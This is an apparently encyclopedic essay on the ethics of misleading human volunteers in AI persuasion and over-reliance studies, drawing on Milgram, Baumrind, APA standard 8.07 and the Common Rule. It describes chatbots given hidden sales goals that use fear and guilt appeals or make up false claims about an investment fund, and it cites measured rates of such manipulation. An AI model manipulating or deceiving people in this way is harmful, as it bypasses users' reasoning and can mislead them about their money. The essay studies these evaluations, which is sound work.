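# The Ethics of Deceiving Human Participants in AI Persuasion and Reliance Evaluations

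## What does deception mean in an AI persuasion or reliance evaluation?

A persuasion evaluation measures how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions. A reliance evaluation measures how readily people follow an AI system's advice, including when the advice is wrong. Companies, government institutes and universities run both kinds of study on paid volunteers, most of whom they recruit online. In many of these studies, the researchers mislead the volunteers about who is advising them, what the study is for, whether the advice is accurate, or whether any money is at stake. Psychologists have argued about such practices since the 1960s. AI adds a difficulty because researchers often want to measure an AI system's ability to mislead people, which is hard to do when the volunteers know everything about the test.

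### What the evaluations measure

In persuasion studies, participants usually rate a belief, often on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot, and then rate the belief again. A control group reads a static text instead. The chatbot's effect is estimated as the difference between the two groups' average shifts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured shifts of this kind after people had asked a chatbot everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some researchers also measure an action, such as a donation, because people can change their rating without being willing to act on it.

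*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. It defines deception as manipulation that instills false beliefs. A chatbot that plays on someone's loneliness to sell a subscription can manipulate them without causing any false belief, so a test of manipulation need not involve lies.

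*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A programmer in a hurry may paste in code from a model they do not much trust. Researchers therefore measure reliance by having participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and answer again. If a participant's first estimate was 40, the AI advised 60 and the final answer is 55, the participant moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, a "weight of advice" of 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, researchers count how often participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

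Researchers can judge whether a participant relied on an AI appropriately only if they know whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can therefore observe over-reliance only when some of the advice is wrong. They can wait for the model to make mistakes or introduce mistakes themselves. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), they planted misinformation in the model's responses, and in *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant received one sound response and two flawed ones.

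Developers run these studies partly because regulators have begun to ask about harmful manipulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The code's wording, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, emphasizes cases "where individuals are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence." A study whose participants know exactly how the chatbot is trying to influence them does not test that part of the risk.

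Companies also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold, which the company calls exploratory, at a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company bases its tests of models for this risk on its studies with human participants.

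Not every developer agrees that such tests are the right tool. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main system for tracking severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks, including influence operations, better than evaluations beforehand. This matters ethically because a study with no value can't justify misleading its participants. But the argument is stronger for propaganda campaigns than for private advice, because monitoring can detect what a chatbot told someone about their savings but not whether it changed their mind.

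### Deception and incomplete disclosure

Informed consent is voluntary agreement to take part in a study, based on an adequate understanding of it. UMaine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* notes that American regulations call for both voluntariness and understanding. Deception undermines understanding, so a person can freely agree to a study they have misunderstood. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people, including the plan, the consent form and, where researchers intend to mislead participants, their reasons. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what was hidden or false, and why. William & Mary's guidance for its researchers, *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, uses a separate word, dehoaxing, for making sure that participants do not leave with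 distressing false beliefs. For example, everyone who took a rigged test learns that the failing score was fake.

Researchers almost never tell participants everything, and ethics boards treat deception differently from incomplete disclosure. Deception is deliberately causing a participant to believe something false about the study or its content. Incomplete disclosure is leaving out information without stating anything false. The University of North Carolina's *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information* gives an example of each. Telling people they did poorly on a quiz, whatever their score, is deception. Giving them a timed test without saying that it is really about background noise is incomplete disclosure.

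Deception is defined by what the participant believes, and incomplete disclosure by what the researcher stated, so a study can meet both definitions if the researcher says nothing false but lets people reach the wrong conclusion. University guidance is inconsistent about such cases. William & Mary defines deception first as misleading people into believing something untrue, then as providing false information. It lists as deception a study in which participants are not told that they are being randomly assigned to groups with different procedures, although nobody has told them anything false. Yet UNC classified as incomplete disclosure a study that looks more misleading, in which participants completed a questionnaire about memories of growing up without knowing that researchers had tailored its statements to their demographics to provoke an emotional response.

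This problem is very common in persuasion evaluations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot could talk ordinary savers into a risky investment. It recruits adults online and gives each a $20 bonus to divide between a savings account with a small guaranteed return and a volatile technology fund that might double the money or lose most of it. Participants make a first split, chat with the assistant for ten minutes and then make a final split. A hidden instruction tells the assistant to recommend the fund, whatever the person's circumstances. A control group reads a neutral fact sheet instead. If the chatbot group moves an average of $6 toward the fund and the control group moves $1, the developer estimates the chatbot's effect at $5.

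Now suppose that everything the chatbot says is true, including that the fund returned 19 percent a year for the past three years. Is anyone deceived? Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where they gave a model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The participant probably believes that the assistant would recommend the savings account if that account suited them better. This belief is false, and the researchers, who wrote the instruction and concealed it, need the participant to hold it for the test to work. There is a case for calling this incomplete disclosure, since the participant has been told nothing false and can weigh each fact on its merits, and salespeople routinely leave out unflattering facts. But a customer knows that a salesperson is selling. Shen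 and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from persuasion by an undisclosed objective that the person has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

One way to decide such cases is to imagine stopping the participant halfway and asking, "Is this assistant trying to push you toward one of the options?" A participant who answers "no" has a false belief, while one who answers "I can't tell" only lacks information. If the researchers presented the assistant as neutral, or let its helpful manner create that impression, they should expect "no," and the study is deceptive even though the chatbot never says anything false. If the consent form warned that the assistant might favor one option, without saying which, the study involves only incomplete disclosure, even with the same chatbot making the same statements. Researchers can check which answer participants would give by asking a few dozen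 people in a pilot.

This test could count too much as deception, since most participants are wrong about some detail of any study. The word "deliberately" limits it to false beliefs that the researchers fostered or designed the study to depend on. Under this test, someone who wrongly assumes that everybody got the same procedure usually hasn't been deceived, although William & Mary's list implies otherwise.

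True statements can also mislead about the investment itself. If the fund lost 45 percent in the year before the three good years and the chatbot leaves that out, the participant gets a false picture of the fund as well as of the adviser. In the context of manipulative interfaces, Deceptive Design's *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation* calls this indirect deception, which means misleading by omission or ambiguous wording without an outright lie.

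### Five things a study can hide

The developer could conceal other things besides the hidden instruction. Each row of the table changes the investment study in one respect.

| Kind of deception | What the developer does | What the participant falsely believes | Decision that the belief affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity deception | Labels the chatbot "Sam, one of our advisers" | A person is advising me | How much weight to give the advice, and how much to reveal about my finances |
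| Purpose deception | Calls the study a usability test of a savings assistant and hides the instruction to push the fund | The assistant is trying to find the split that suits me | Whether to join the study, and whether to discount the advice |
| Content deception | Has the chatbot claim that the fund has never had a losing year | The fund is safer than it is | How to split the money, and perhaps what to do with my own savings later |
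| Stakes deception | Pays everyone the full $20 whatever they choose | My split determines my pay | How much risk to take, and how hard to think about it |
| Covert field experiment | Runs the test on customers of a real banking app, without telling them | This is the app's ordinary advice | Whether to be in a study at all, and where to put real savings |

In identity deception, software can pose as a person, as in the table, or a hidden person can type the answers of a supposed AI. William & Mary gives an example that has long been common in laboratory studies, in which people think they are competing against another participant but are playing against a computer.

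Purpose deception can take two forms, separately or together. Researchers may give a false account of the study, which Brigham Young University's guidance, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, lists as an example of deception. Or they may describe the study accurately but leave out the goal the chatbot is pursuing. Either way, the false belief can affect the decision to take part, because a person who would never volunteer as the target of a sales pitch might happily test a savings app. UNC offers researchers a sample line for the consent form, "Not all study details have been explained." This line moves a study from deception toward incomplete disclosure only if participants take it as a warning about the chatbot, and they may well read it as boilerplate.

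Reliance evaluations use content deception more than any other kind, because over-reliance shows up only when the advice is wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not fully remove the deception. A participant who reads the warning and then gets flawed answers two times in three knows that AI can be wrong, but very likely still has a false belief about this assistant. Other kinds of deception create false beliefs about the study, which mostly stop mattering when it ends. Content deception creates false beliefs about the world, such as that technology funds never have a losing year, and participants can act on these a month later.

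Stakes deception usually means leading participants to believe that a choice counts when it does not. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, for instance, used invented funds and charities. Telling participants that a round is only practice when it will decide their pay would also be stakes deception, and would be harder on them.

A covert field experiment differs from the first four rows, where the participant has agreed to something, though not quite to what happened. The bank's customers have not agreed to anything, and their own savings are at risk. Several kinds of deception can also occur together, as they did when University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debate forum under accounts that passed for human, without telling the members they were in an experiment.

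### When the model does the deceiving

In every row of the table, the researchers are deceivers because they chose what to hide. A model under test can also mislead people, and evaluations are partly meant to measure how often it does. Either can happen without the other. If the developer warns participants that the chatbot may give them false information about the fund, and the chatbot then generates the false claim that the fund has never had a losing year, the researchers have still been honest. In the version where every statement was true, the researchers deceived participants even though the model produced no false statements.

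Researchers are responsible for the model's deception as well as their own when they cause or can foresee it but give participants no reason to expect it. This responsibility does not depend on whether a language model deceives in the full sense, which seems to require an intention.

The clearest case of deception is when a researcher instructs the AI to lie. Psychologists have long used confederates, people who pose as fellow participants and follow the researcher's script, and everyone holds the researcher responsible for any lie in that script. A researcher who instructs a chatbot to misstate a fund's record is also responsible for the lie, and has no actor to share the blame.

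The case is harder when the developer supplies only the goal and the chatbot makes up the claim about losing years unprompted. Although no one wrote that lie, the developer gave the model a reason to mislead and put it in front of people, and the result was foreseeable. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8 percent of responses from a model with a covert goal and no instruction to use them. Most such cues are not false statements, so this figure does not estimate how often models lie, but it does mean that a developer who sets a hidden goal should expect some manipulation. EU lawmakers took a similar approach to products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even without intent to manipulate.

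If the chatbot has no hidden goal and gets the fund's record wrong in a way that nobody anticipated, the developer has not deceived the participant, because it did not cause the false belief deliberately. The developer still has the transcripts, and once it finds the error, it has a duty to correct it with the participant. But if the developer picked the question because the model tends to get it wrong, as researchers studying over-reliance have good reason to do, the error is as deliberate as one it planted.

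## What is wrong with deceiving a research participant?

### The dispute over Milgram's experiment

In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963) recruited people for what he described as a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give another volunteer an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to make each shock stronger than the last. The machine had 30 switches marked up to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock." The other volunteer was an actor, the shocks were fake, and Milgram was studying obedience. Milgram (1981) later reported that 26 of the 40 participants gave the highest shocks. Many participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some had uncontrollable fits of laughter. Milgram had deceived them about both what he was studying (purpose deception) and whether their choices hurt anyone (stakes deception).

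Diana Baumrind (1964), in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, replied that participants have a right to expect a psychologist to care about their welfare. She thought researchers could usually get what they wanted without harming anyone if they considered participants' interests when planning. She considered loss of dignity, self-esteem and "trust in rational authority" the most harmful experiences in the long run. She also objected to what she called "inflicted insight," which Herrera (2001) discusses in *Ethics, Deception, and 'Those Milgram Experiments'*. For example, a man who had volunteered for a study of learning found out, without having asked to, that he would hurt a stranger when instructed to.

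Milgram answered that he had not set out to cause stress, and that his results had disturbed people more than his methods. According to Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*, he asked who would have objected "if everyone had broken off at 'slight shock.'" He also had a survey in which, according to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43 percent of participants were very glad to have taken part, 40 percent were glad, and 1.3 percent were sorry or very sorry, with little difference between those who had obeyed and those who had not. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 64 percent said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over.

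Milgram mailed the questionnaire to 800 participants together with a report on why the deception had been necessary, so they had his defense when they answered. The figures are still hard to reconcile with widespread lasting misery, but they concern only the complaint about distress. If a friend secretly reads your diary and then gives you excellent advice, you may be glad of the advice, but the friend was still wrong to read the diary. Milgram's question about "slight shock" also concerns only distress. Perhaps nobody would have complained if everyone had stopped at the first switch, but he would still have told the same lies to the same people.

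Kelman's *Human use of human subjects* (1967) moved the argument from one notorious experiment to the whole practice of deceiving participants. He did not want to abolish the practice, and *Deception in Experiments* quotes his view that many significant problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception," at least with the methods of the time. He was troubled that researchers lied to participants, misled them about the purpose of an interaction and made promises they did not mean to keep. They would not treat other people this way, but felt justified because it was research.

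Kelman also thought that some lies damage the relationship between researcher and participant more than others. If a person has agreed to be in an experiment, the effects of a lie told during it can be partly confined to the experiment, but a lie about the agreement itself, such as a deceptive debriefing, affects the whole relationship. By this reasoning, a developer that recruits savers for a "usability test" and then has a chatbot try to sell them a risky fund has done something worse than one that describes the study honestly and misstates one detail during it.

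Baumrind's position hardened, and by the 1970s she held that deceiving participants wrongs them even if it causes no stress or lasting harm. She said she would not do it even with the community's approval. According to *Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013), she stood by her objections some fifty years after first making them. How much harm deception does is partly an empirical question. But if Baumrind is right, something is wrong even with deception that upsets nobody, and her critics are entitled to ask what it is.

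### Four arguments against deception

The usual answer is that deception prevents informed consent, which depends on understanding. A participant who has a false belief about an important part of the study does not understand it, so the researchers lack that person's consent even if they have a signed form. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* (1999) sets out this conflict and adds that it matters even to people who don't follow Kant. People usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so letting them choose tends to make their lives go better.

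The obvious objection is that nobody understands everything about a study, and people often make sensible choices on partial information. Clarke himself describes a shopper who buys a new food without understanding its ingredients because she trusts the regulator. Herrera compares research participants to patients who accept anesthesia, temporarily giving up control for a purpose they share.

Both examples are sound, but the shopper knows that she doesn't understand the ingredients and the patient knows that he will be unconscious, whereas the saver in the "usability test" thinks she already knows what the assistant is for. So the objection works for studies that tell participants some information is being withheld, but not for studies that deceive them without warning.

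*Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) uses an example to show that a participant can lack information that matters to her without the researcher having been dishonest. A participant hates pink and would have stayed away if she had known that the laboratory walls were pink. A researcher who never thought to mention the walls has not been dishonest, but one who deliberately kept something from her, on the grounds that no reasonable person would mind, does not have the same excuse.

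The Kantian argument starts from the principle that we should never treat people merely as means. A researcher who hides a study's purpose seems to do this, because they use the participant's time and effort for an end the participant has had no chance to adopt. Baumrind added that deception makes participants useful to science but denies them the chance to be generous by knowingly putting up with discomfort, and to take some credit for the result. Um also argues that thanking someone for taking part in a study they would have refused is a bit like a thief thanking his victim.

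Herrera accepts that unannounced deception uses people for ends they cannot share, but denies that this has to be abuse. He wants critics to show that it harmed the participants. Another possible reply is that participants do share the end, if it is described broadly enough. Most people who join a study are happy to contribute to knowledge, and many savers would be pleased to hear that they had helped to catch a manipulative chatbot. This reply is good where almost anybody would endorse the hidden purpose, but much weaker where people might reasonably object to it, for instance if the developer also plans to use the transcripts to make its product more persuasive. In both cases, the researchers are guessing what participants would endorse, because they have not asked them.

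Baumrind put great weight on trust. People who enter a study drop some of their ordinary caution. They answer personal questions, follow odd instructions and believe what the experimenter tells them, because they assume that researchers are bound by professional ethics in a way that salespeople are not. A researcher who exploits this betrays a trust that a salesperson never had. Baumrind published the account of a woman who, at 18, was proud when an interviewer praised her stories about some pictures, and then learned that the praise was part of the experiment. She felt ashamed of letting herself be duped, told no one for eight years, and came away with less confidence in her own judgment.

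A researcher can only betray trust that someone has given, though. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, point out that psychology students often know that experimenters sometimes deceive people, while patients legitimately expect the truth from their doctors. Someone who has done two hundred online studies and assumes that each one contains a trick may be closer to the students. But Baumrind noticed that deception fools people who still trust researchers and merely confirms the cynicism of those who don't, so it is hardest to justify when it works. In a chatbot study, participants may also trust the chatbot itself. Someone thoroughly suspicious of psychologists can still believe that a polished savings assistant is trying to help.

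Miller and colleagues also argue that deception conflicts with the aims of science, because science exists to discover and communicate the truth, and a researcher who deceives participants pursues that aim by lying. As it stands, this is the weakest of the four arguments. A false cover story need not put anything false into the published results, and publication usually reveals the lie. Undercover police officers also lie to find things out, and we do not normally think this makes their work self-contradictory.

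The argument has more force against content deception, where the study itself spreads a falsehood about the world. If a participant leaves believing that a technology fund has never had a losing year, a project meant to produce knowledge has also left someone misinformed. Miller and colleagues also worry about how habitual lying affects researchers, and Um cites a research confederate who continued to feel doubt and guilt about their role. Herrera replies that ethical oversight exists to protect participants rather than researchers. He is right about the job of an ethics board, but a laboratory might still care that it is training its staff to deceive people.

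### Small wrongs, large benefits

None of these arguments shows that deception is always wrong, all things considered. Researchers who defend it mostly argue that it is brief and mild, and that the knowledge gained may help many people. Clarke quotes the psychologist Alan Elms, who wrote that "the principal danger to the typical subject is boredom." An AI evaluation, for example, might mislead 300 people for ten minutes and so stop a developer from releasing an assistant that would push a million customers into bad investments. It is hard to argue that the brief deception matters more than preventing those losses.

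Clarke complains that researchers assert the importance of their own work but hardly ever weigh a particular study's benefits against the burdens on its participants. He could find no attempt to quantify the benefits and make that comparison. He also objects that most of the benefits go to researchers and to science in general, while the deceived participants bear almost all of the burdens, an arrangement that medical research no longer accepts.

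Herrera thinks this requirement is impossible to meet, since nobody knows what an experiment will show before running it, and critics who dismiss a study as worthless are also guessing. Clarke's point about who bears the burden also counts less against a safety evaluation than against most psychology studies, because participants use chatbots themselves and benefit if those chatbots are safer. But the developer has a commercial interest in the test, which is a good reason not to let the developer alone weigh the burdens against the benefits.

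Baumrind objected to weighing harms against benefits study by study. She was a rule-utilitarian, which means that she judged acts by the general rules they fall under, and the rules by the good they do. The rule here is something like "deceive people whenever you estimate that the benefits outweigh the harms," and any researcher with an optimistic estimate could use it. People can only plan their lives if others mostly tell the truth and keep their promises, so she thought that such a general license would do far more harm than any single study suggests. Her theory allows exceptions in principle, where a weightier rule conflicts with the rule requiring consent. Even Um, who does not argue from consequences at all, accepts that something as important as an urgent medical discovery could justify deceiving people. So the appeal to benefits can succeed, but it needs a benefit that the researchers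 could not get honestly and that is more specific than "this will advance our understanding of persuasion."

Some defenders say instead that the critics are objecting to something ordinary. Miller and colleagues discuss Clifford Nass, a communication professor at Stanford, who said that we teach children to deceive and call it politeness, and that advertising has always been about deceiving. They answer that we excuse polite lies because they are meant to benefit the person who hears them, whereas researchers deceive participants to benefit science and society.

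That answer covers politeness but not advertising, since advertisers do not mislead customers for the customers' own good. A better reply is that people usually know when they are looking at an advertisement and can discount it. When they can't tell, as with a paid review that looks like a customer's, most of us think the advertiser has done something wrong. Saying that a practice is common is not much of a defense if people complain whenever they find out about it.

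### Would most participants have agreed?

A more promising defense is that most participants would have agreed to the study if they had known everything about it. Clarke discusses a proposal to check this by describing the deception to "peer consultants," people drawn at random from the group the study will recruit from, and asking whether they would mind. If nearly all of them say they wouldn't, the researchers go ahead on the basis of what he calls anticipated consent.

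Suppose that the developer of the savings assistant does this, and 97 of 100 consultants say that they would have joined anyway. If it then recruits 1,000 people, about 30 of them would have refused. One of them might have lost her savings to a persuasive adviser two years ago. She would gladly test an app but would never volunteer to receive a sales pitch. The other 970 cannot give permission on her behalf, and telling her afterwards that most people don't mind only informs her that she is in the minority.

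Um argues that researchers ask for consent to find out whether this particular person is willing, and a person may refuse for a bad reason or for no reason. Even an accurate estimate of what reasonable people would say doesn't establish that this person is willing. Clarke reaches the same conclusion from autonomy. He takes autonomy to mean being the author of one's own actions, and a person doesn't become the author of an action because someone else correctly predicted it.

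We sometimes rely on this sort of prediction. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because nearly anyone would want them to, and because they have no way of asking. The researchers could ask, but they choose not to because asking would spoil the experiment. That may be a good reason, but it is the researchers' reason and not the participant's.

The peer survey is still useful. If 40 of the 100 consultants had objected, the developer would know that its plan was much worse than it had thought, and it might learn which part people minded. Screening can also reduce the number of people likely to refuse, for example by leaving out those who have recently lost money to fraud. Even so, the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants, and if only one in a hundred people would refuse, a study of that size would include about 100 of them.

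### The right not to be deceived

The woman in the example seems to have a right, and Um tries to say what it is. He starts from everyone's interest in being in touch with reality. That interest supports a modest claim on other people. They need not tell us everything, but they should not deceive us and so interfere with our attempts to find out the truth, at least without a good reason. Participants have an additional claim against researchers, which covers the purpose, methods, risks and benefits of the study they are in.

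This right is different from the right to make one's own choices. In Um's example, if you deceive me about my bank balance, you wrong me even if I had no intention of spending any of the money. In the same way, a researcher can wrong a participant who would have joined anyway and who does not mind when she learns the truth. Um compares this to mistreating people so servile that they believe they have no rights, which is wrong even if they do not complain.

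The bank balance example won't persuade a consequentialist, who will say that a person loses nothing if the false belief doesn't change what they do or feel. Um has to answer that being wrong about your own life is bad in itself when someone else has arranged it. Readers who find that implausible will think the right protects only people's choices and feelings. Um also says that weightier considerations can override the right, so his view may seem close to the weighing of harms and benefits that he wanted to avoid. The main difference is that Um requires researchers to look for a way to get the participant's permission before they ask whether the study is valuable enough to do without it.

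Participants can permit deception because the right belongs to them and they can waive it. Poker players, for example, agree that others may bluff about their cards, so a bluff wrongs nobody. They have not agreed that someone may hide an ace up his sleeve, so a player who does this is cheating, even though both acts deceive people about cards. A waiver therefore has to come from the person being deceived, before the deception, and it covers only what that person agreed to. In Um's comparison, taking someone's money is borrowing if they gave permission and stealing if they did not. Asking for forgiveness later does not turn stealing into borrowing, because by then the owner can no longer refuse.

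In authorized deception, participants accept in advance that researchers will mislead them about something. This is an attempt to get such a waiver, but Um thinks a blanket warning is too vague to provide one. In the savings study, the warning "The assistant may try to steer you toward one option" would cover a hidden instruction to recommend the technology fund. It would not cover a false claim about the fund's past returns, because a person can be willing to face a biased adviser but not a lying one.

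Some strict defenders of informed consent might refuse to accept even a clear waiver. Herrera finds this oddly paternalistic for anyone who claims to respect autonomy, since it stops adults from taking a risk they understand and accept. He seems right, provided that the waiver is real. A sentence in the middle of a long consent form hardly counts, because most people scroll past it.

### Does a manipulation test commit the wrong it measures?

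Tests of manipulation raise a problem beyond what researchers conceal, and it follows from the evaluators' own definitions. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, where a person ends up with a belief or choice that is bad for them, from process harm, where someone bypasses the person's capacity to reason. Manipulation may not lead to a bad outcome, but they write that it "always creates process harm," because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate. They call this harm pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it.

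To find out how often a model manipulates people, and how effectively, researchers must let it try on somebody. Each attempt does process harm to that person, and because the researchers arranged it, they are responsible for some of the harm they want to prevent. In the DeepMind study, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques on roughly a third of the participants, about 3,400 people. When they counted the techniques in the conversations about public policy, they found at least one in 30.3 percent of the model's responses to this group.

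A test can wrong participants by manipulating them even if it changes no one's mind. If manipulation harms people whatever its outcome, a failed guilt trip harms them too. A participant may also change her mind because the chatbot made a good argument, which is not manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The wrong therefore depends on the attempts to manipulate, so a study in which no participant changed their mind could involve as much of it as one with large effects.

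Car makers avoid a similar problem by using crash-test dummies. Akbulut and colleagues consider simulated users, but argue that such tests are only as good as the simulation, and that manipulation succeeds only if an actual human changes their view.

Evaluators could avoid this problem by denying that process harm matters in itself. EU law prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and nobody suffers significant harm by misallocating a one-dollar bonus. But evaluators would then lose most of their reason for counting manipulative techniques. They could still count them as warning signs of bad outcomes, although the study found them unreliable as signs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people or groups was associated with more. It would therefore be unclear why anyone should worry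 that a model used these techniques in 30 percent of its responses.

Akbulut and colleagues also write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible. Taken literally, alongside their definition, this would rule out their own study. The charitable reading is that they mean serious harm, and that process harm in a short conversation is real but small. On that reading, the test is a minor wrong that still needs a justification.

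Consent would be the best justification. A boxer who agrees to a fight is not assaulted when he gets hit. Likewise, a person who agrees to let a chatbot try to manipulate her, knowing roughly what that involves, has waived her complaint even if the chatbot bypasses her judgment. The participants in DeepMind's finance and health studies had not agreed to this. The researchers told them that they were trying out an AI investment or health platform, and agreeing to that does not include letting the platform exploit their fears. A warning that the assistant "may be biased" would have covered one-sided arguments, but hardly attempts to make people doubt their own perception, which was one of the techniques the researchers looked for.

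The funds and supplements were fictitious, which limited outcome harm, but process harm does not depend on what the person stands to lose. Low stakes at most make it milder, since a chatbot that frightens you about an invented supplement intrudes less than one that frightens you about your own medication. The public policy conversations were not low-stakes in this sense, because they could change a participant's mind about real policies in her own country, such as reform of India's farm subsidies.

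Correcting people afterwards does not solve the problem, because they have already been deceived. The DeepMind participants watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and took a quiz on it, which is more than many studies require. At best, such a debriefing removes false beliefs and lets people reconsider their decisions, but it cannot change the fact that the chatbot did not reason with them honestly. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which victims should receive but which does not cancel the infringement of their rights.

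Without specific consent, evaluators have to justify the manipulation by the value of the results and the lack of a less manipulative way to get them. If each attempt at manipulation is a small wrong, every additional participant adds to the wrong as well as to the expense. The returns also diminish quickly, because quadrupling the number of people in a group only halves the margin of error. If a developer can decide whether to release its model after testing 500 people, it needs a reason to manipulate 2,000.

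## What do research rules and AI law allow?

Most research rules permit deception on certain conditions, and which rules apply depends largely on who runs the study and who pays for it. A psychologist at an American university who hides a chatbot's instructions from participants may have to satisfy a professional code, federal regulations and her university's policy. An engineer running the same study with a company's money may not have to satisfy any of them.

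### The psychologists' code

The American Psychological Association (APA) sets conditions for deception in standard 8.07 of its ethics code, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reprints. Psychologists must determine that the study's "significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value" justifies the deception. The developer of the savings assistant would have to name a decision that the result would inform, such as whether to release the model. Another demonstration that a chatbot can influence what people do with a few dollars of bonus money would probably not be enough.

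Psychologists must also determine that no effective method without deception is feasible. The developer can't just assert that savers who know about the sales pitch will resist it. It could first try an honest version on a few hundred people, warning them that the assistant may favor one option. If warned savers move about as much money as unwarned ones, the deception is unnecessary and 8.07 rules it out.

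Psychologists may not deceive participants about research that the psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Milgram could hardly have complied with this rule after seeing his first participants tremble and stutter. A study in which people chat with an AI about a $20 bonus easily complies, unless the chatbot is told to frighten people about their retirement and some participants are deep in debt.

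Psychologists must explain the deception to participants as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. A developer that recruits savers over six weeks could therefore wait six weeks to tell the first participants about the deception, so that they don't warn later ones. This delay does little harm if the developer hid the assistant's goal. It is harder to defend if the chatbot falsely claimed that technology funds never have a losing year, because participants could invest their own money based on that claim before learning it was false.

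Standard 8.07 does not require that participants would still have joined if they had known the truth. The APA's 1992 code prohibited deception about significant aspects of a study that would affect people's willingness to take part, such as physical risks or unpleasant emotional experiences. The association dropped this wording in 2002, but Oregon State still tells its researchers not to deceive participants about anything that would affect their willingness to join. The "usability test" can pass under 8.07 but fails under the university's policy, because someone who had lost her savings to a persuasive adviser would have refused a sales pitch.

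The APA has also narrowed the standard's scope. The 1982 wording, which Athabasca University's *Principle E* quotes, applied to "concealment or deception," while 8.07 mentions only deception. A psychologist who withholds the assistant's goal without creating a false belief about it does not have to meet 8.07's conditions, but the code's ordinary consent standard still requires her to tell participants the purpose of the research.

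The American Psychological Association is now rewriting its whole ethics code. The draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would let psychologists use deception only if the value of the research "cannot be achieved through non-deceptive methods." This is stricter about alternatives than the current code, because "cannot" is harder to show than "not feasible." But the draft drops the requirement that the value be significant enough to justify the deception. Read literally, it would allow deception in a trivial study if no other method could produce the result. The draft also makes psychologists responsible for content when they use AI in their professional work, so a psychologist could not easily blame the chatbot for a false claim about the fund.

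According to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), the task force received more than 2,650 comments on the draft and planned to write another draft. The revision was still unfinished in August 2026, when a convention session in the American Psychological Association's *Ethics Committee Presents* was due to discuss the "current draft." Standard 8.07 applies until the association adopts a new code.

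### Altering consent under the Common Rule

The Common Rule is the set of regulations that American federal agencies share for research on people, and the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains its text. Researchers must normally explain a study's purposes and procedures. An IRB can approve a consent form that omits or changes such elements if it documents five findings:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
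2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the change.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
4. The change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. Participants will get additional information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine tests. Savers often hear sales talk, so a ten-minute chat about a $20 bonus very likely qualifies. Oddly, the comparison with daily life also means that a study of a manipulative chatbot becomes easier to classify as minimal risk if such chatbots become common.

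The finding about rights and welfare is harder to make. The savings study poses little risk to participants' welfare, but if Um is correct that participants have a right not to be deceived about the study they are in, every deceptive study adversely affects their rights unless they have waived that right. Boards approve such studies, so they evidently consider a narrower set of rights.

A further restriction matters more for this example. An IRB that alters consent must still require that people be given the information "a reasonable person would want to have" when deciding whether to take part. A reasonable saver would probably want to know that the savings assistant has instructions to sell her a volatile fund. If so, the board cannot approve the "usability test" as an altered consent form, even if it can make all five findings.

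Yet the board could use the same five findings to waive consent altogether. On paper, then, the developer may find it easier to get permission to skip consent than to use a misleading consent form. A board can avoid this result by finding that a reasonable person would not need the hidden detail to decide whether to take part. That finding is believable when the hidden detail is that a quiz is really about background noise, but much less so when it is a sales pitch.

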